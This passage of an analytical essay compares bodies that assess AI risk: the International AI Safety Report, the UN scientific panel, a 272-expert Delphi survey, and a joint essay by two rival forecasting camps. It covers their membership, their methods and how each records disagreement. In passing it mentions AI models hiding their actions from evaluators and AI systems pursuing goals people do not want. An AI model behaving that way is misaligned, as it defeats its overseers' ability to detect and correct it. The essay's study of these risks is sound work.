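A better test of judgement about danger would follow Cooke's rule that test questions should come from the same field as the unknown quantity. Forecasters could predict how often evaluators will catch models hiding their actions, or how many attacks on hospitals investigators will trace to AI agents in the following year. The questions would have to differ enough that one bad incident could not decide most of the answers. They would test beliefs about how AI systems fail and how well people respond, which is where the two camps disagree. Good answers would not prove that someone is right about extinction, since a person may judge common accidents well and unprecedented ones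 badly.

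## Which forums now assess AI risk, and whom do they bring together?

Governments get much of their advice on AI risk from groups of experts who write a report together. Unlike forecasters, these groups are rarely scored on accuracy. Four recent efforts to assess AI risk are a yearly report by an international team, a scientific panel at the United Nations, a survey of 272 risk specialists, and an essay that two opposed groups drafted jointly. They differ in who takes part, what question they answer, what happens when members disagree, and whether anyone can check the answer later.

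### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for a shared account of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, led that edition and the second, which came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The British government commissioned the second edition and its AI Security Institute helped to run it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

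The 2026 edition lists 34 writers, including Bengio. It lists their institutions but not their departments, so they are easier to count by employer than by discipline.

| Main employer of the 2026 writers | Number |
|---|---|
| Universities and academic research institutes | 19 |
| Think tanks and small research organisations | 12 |
| Government agency | 1 |
| Independent | 2 |

At least two of the writers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Carina Prunkl, are philosophers, and Prunkl is one of the two lead writers. About 17 of the 24 senior advisers are computer scientists or engineers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The rest include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts, but no philosopher, historian or theologian.

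The writers describe what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but make no policy recommendations. The second edition covers less than the first, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

When reviewers object to a draft, the writers decide whether to change it, and Bengio has the final say. The governments' nominees give only technical comments, so they cannot block a sentence the way IPCC delegates can. A disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, so readers cannot tell who disagreed with what.

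The writers hold very different views. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society gradually, worked alongside Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might rapidly speed up its own development. The report describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Kapoor and Davidson could both accept this range, but it is so wide that no outcome could prove it wrong.

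The second edition added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make its outlook more specific. Its statements about current systems are easy to check, and some soon went out of date. According to the report in February, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May the evaluator METR had measured just over three hours for one Anthropic model.

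### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after governments agreed on the idea at a 2024 summit, according to the United Nations. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve until February 2029. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments or employers.

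The membership of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is broader than the author list of the *International AI Safety Report*. Applicants worked in fields including machine learning, public health, child development and human rights, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) says the members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and cover core technology, applications, security, policy and ethics. The General Assembly held a recorded vote on the appointments because the United States requested one, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*. Countries usually request a recorded vote when they want their position on the record.

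The panel also has a broader question, which covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists seven themes, ranging from security and the economy to culture and child safety. The panel produced a first assessment of all seven in less than five months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss how to govern AI.

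Unlike the *International AI Safety Report*, the UN panel has an explicit duty to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. This is difficult because its members have to decide which minority views deserve space. The committee on earthquake hazards faced the same problem and asked its experts to estimate how much support each view had among informed scientists. The panel could do the same for disputed claims about AI.

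The panel plans to issue thematic briefs, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Because the same 40 people will report every year, readers should be able to compare their statements with what happened. But checking the main warning in the initial report, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities, would require a list of safeguards and a way to measure how well each one works. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know." The report is more cautious and says that any snapshot of the field will need revision.

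### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi study asked 272 participants from 37 countries for numerical estimates. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 45% worked for universities, 24% for other research organisations and 17% for companies. Only nine participants worked for companies that build the most advanced models. Participants described their expertise by type of risk, so the results do not show how engineers' answers differed from those of lawyers or philosophers.

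The organisers asked about 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). Someone who gives 20 points to catastrophic harm, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor has an average of 3.5. Participants did this twice, first assuming no new precautions and then assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective ones.

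The survey ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Between rounds, participants saw how others had answered and read their anonymous reasons, partly in summaries written by AI. They could then revise their ratings. The headline results are the final ratings, so they don't show how far the panel's views moved. Some comments do describe a change. One participant switched from rating schools and universities minimally vulnerable to failures involving several AI systems to rating them "highly vulnerable" after reading other people's reasons. Another read the comments and kept the same rating. The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

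MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports as a main finding that the five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Ranking risks by the chance of catastrophe gives a slightly different order.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
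|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues goals people don't want | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

The ranking is less certain than it looks. The risks ranked third, fourth and fifth by average severity scored 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44, which is practically a tie. Different groups also rated different risks, ranging from 34 specialists for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. People may specialise in the risks that worry them most, so each group could have overrated its own subject. When all participants could choose three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure and twentieth by average severity.

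The probabilities are also hard to combine. The panel gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least about 89% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 22% if they all led to the same catastrophe. The researchers expected the risks to be correlated and warned readers not to assume that the panel thought a catastrophe was likely.

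Disagreement is easier to see in this study than in the *International AI Safety Report*. The researchers published excerpts from participants' comments, including contradictory ones. They counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within a point of the median and most were equal to it. Of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers thought better evidence could settle most disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about who is responsible were mostly about values.

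Anyone can compare the forecasts with events in 2030, at least for harms with a clear threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It will be much harder to say whether AI has caused a "global democratic collapse". The researchers acknowledged that risk specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to MIT, had no influence on the data or their interpretation. Many participants also co-wrote the paper, so in effect they helped report their own opinions.

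### What the authors of two rival essays agreed on

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop that brought together people with the opposing views set out in two widely read essays from that April. *AI 2027* described how AI might automate AI research and then quickly surpass people at everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

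Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had attended, then drafted a list of points that both sides might accept. Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027* rewrote it with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, until each was satisfied. They published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The group was small and mostly technical, although Kokotajlo had studied philosophy before working at OpenAI.

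The essay has eleven points, five of them about the future. Its main expectations are:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on the tests that developers were using in 2025.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple chores such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- "Strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, will probably not arrive before 2029.
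- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

The other six points of agreement mostly concern policy. They include the views that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that independent auditors should test advanced models, and that rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

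The essay states the remaining disagreements next to the points they qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would need long real-world experience to reach strong AGI, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate once AI can do AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their April estimates. They also believe most other safeguards would fail against superhuman systems unless those systems had the right goals.

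Two of the four expectations are only that something "may" happen, so they cannot turn out wrong. The fourth is firmer and already looks doubtful, because an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. One could reply that a proof is not a discovery about the natural world, but "new science" was never defined. Both sides seem to have been too cautious here. Their agreement made the claim look safer than it was, because two groups that start from the same picture of current systems can make the same mistake.

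The essay was easier to agree on because it concentrated on the next few years, and the longer-term dispute continued elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, including the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. In a guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. The essay describes work in progress on measurements that would show early on which future was arriving. These would be more useful than another list of shared opinions if both sides say in advance what each result would mean.

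### Technical and industry voices

Critics of such bodies argue that they listen too much to engineers and companies and too little to the people AI affects. The UN's human rights chief warned that developers who don't understand basic social and ethical principles might create a "Frankenstein's monster", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. The warning was about developers, but it also applies to expert panels if their members don't understand those principles.

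The evidence that technical experts dominate is fairly strong. Roughly seven in ten senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* are computer scientists or engineers, and its second edition dropped subjects that AI ethics researchers study, such as bias and privacy. The Delphi study recruited only specialists, although its participants rated AI users and the general public as the people most vulnerable to AI risks. Of the 211 participants who gave their region, 79% came from North America or Europe and two from Africa.

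The evidence on industry is weaker. No writer of the 2026 report lists a leading AI company as an employer. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the draft, but so did 30 organisations listed as civil society. One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, so the two groups are not always clearly separate. Companies also have indirect influence that membership lists don't show, because they hold much of the data on how their models behave.

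The usual argument for a narrower membership is that a wider one makes it harder to agree on technical findings. Bengio gave a related reason for the narrower scope, that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and added that the UN panel covers the broader questions. The two Asilomar meetings partly support the argument about membership, since the narrow one in 1975 ended in a joint statement and the broader one in 2025 did not.

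But a division of labour between the two AI bodies could deepen the split between safety and ethics researchers, who already publish and collaborate separately. Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, a member of the UN panel, told UN News (2026) that the panel was looking beyond mathematics and algorithms to keep people central to decisions. Its first full report will test whether such a mixed group can also be precise.

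The reply is also weaker when a forum chooses its questions or decides who should be responsible for harm. Engineers know more than others about how a model fails, but not about which failures matter most. The Cambridge citizen board drew on both kinds of judgement. Its lay members questioned scientists about the danger and then decided what safeguards to recommend.

### Design features compared

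The four AI forums share some features with the earlier ones and lack others.

| Forum | Outside review | Questions with known answers | Lay members | Published dissent | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Not before the vote | No | No | No, though a few voted against | Yes, through the NIH guidelines |
| Cambridge citizen board, 1976–77 | The board was itself an outside review | No | Yes | None, as the vote was unanimous | Yes, in 1981 |
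| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Yes, after publication | No | No | Yes, in the later review | Yes, in 1990 |
| Warnock Committee, 1982–84 | Debate in Parliament | No | Yes, alongside specialists | Yes, by seven of 16 members | Possible, but the limit is still 14 days |
| IPCC report, 1995 | Yes, by experts and governments | No | No | Partly, as the summary conflicted with a chapter | Yes, in later reports |
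| Earthquake panels, since 1997 | Yes, from the start | No | No | Yes, as part of the estimate | Yes |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Teams read each other's arguments | Yes, as questions resolve | No, but half were generalist forecasters | Yes, as separate medians | Accuracy check in 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes, by experts, companies and civil society | No | No | Only as ranges in the text | Yes, in new editions |
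| UN panel | Governments discuss the result | No | No | Required by its mandate | Yes, every year |
| Delphi study, 2025 | The funder and six testers checked the design | No, but the forecasts have a date | No | Yes, in anonymous comments | Only between rounds |
| Joint essay, 2025 | A magazine editor | No, but some expectations have a date | No | Yes, next to each point | Shared measurements planned |

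The AI forums are better than most earlier ones at planning for revision. The reactor study's successor came 15 years later, whereas the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came after about one. But a new edition corrects an old one only if somebody compares them. The 2026 edition opens with a list of developments since the previous year, but the list doesn't show which earlier judgements were wrong.

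None of the four tested its members on questions with known answers, although this would be easy to add. Before starting work on an edition, each writer could privately forecast 20 things that will be known within a year, such as the longest software task AI can complete reliably or the number of serious incidents companies report. The organisers could then publish the scores by field. The scores would show whether the team's computer scientists, economists and philosophers differ in accuracy, though not whose view of extinction is right.
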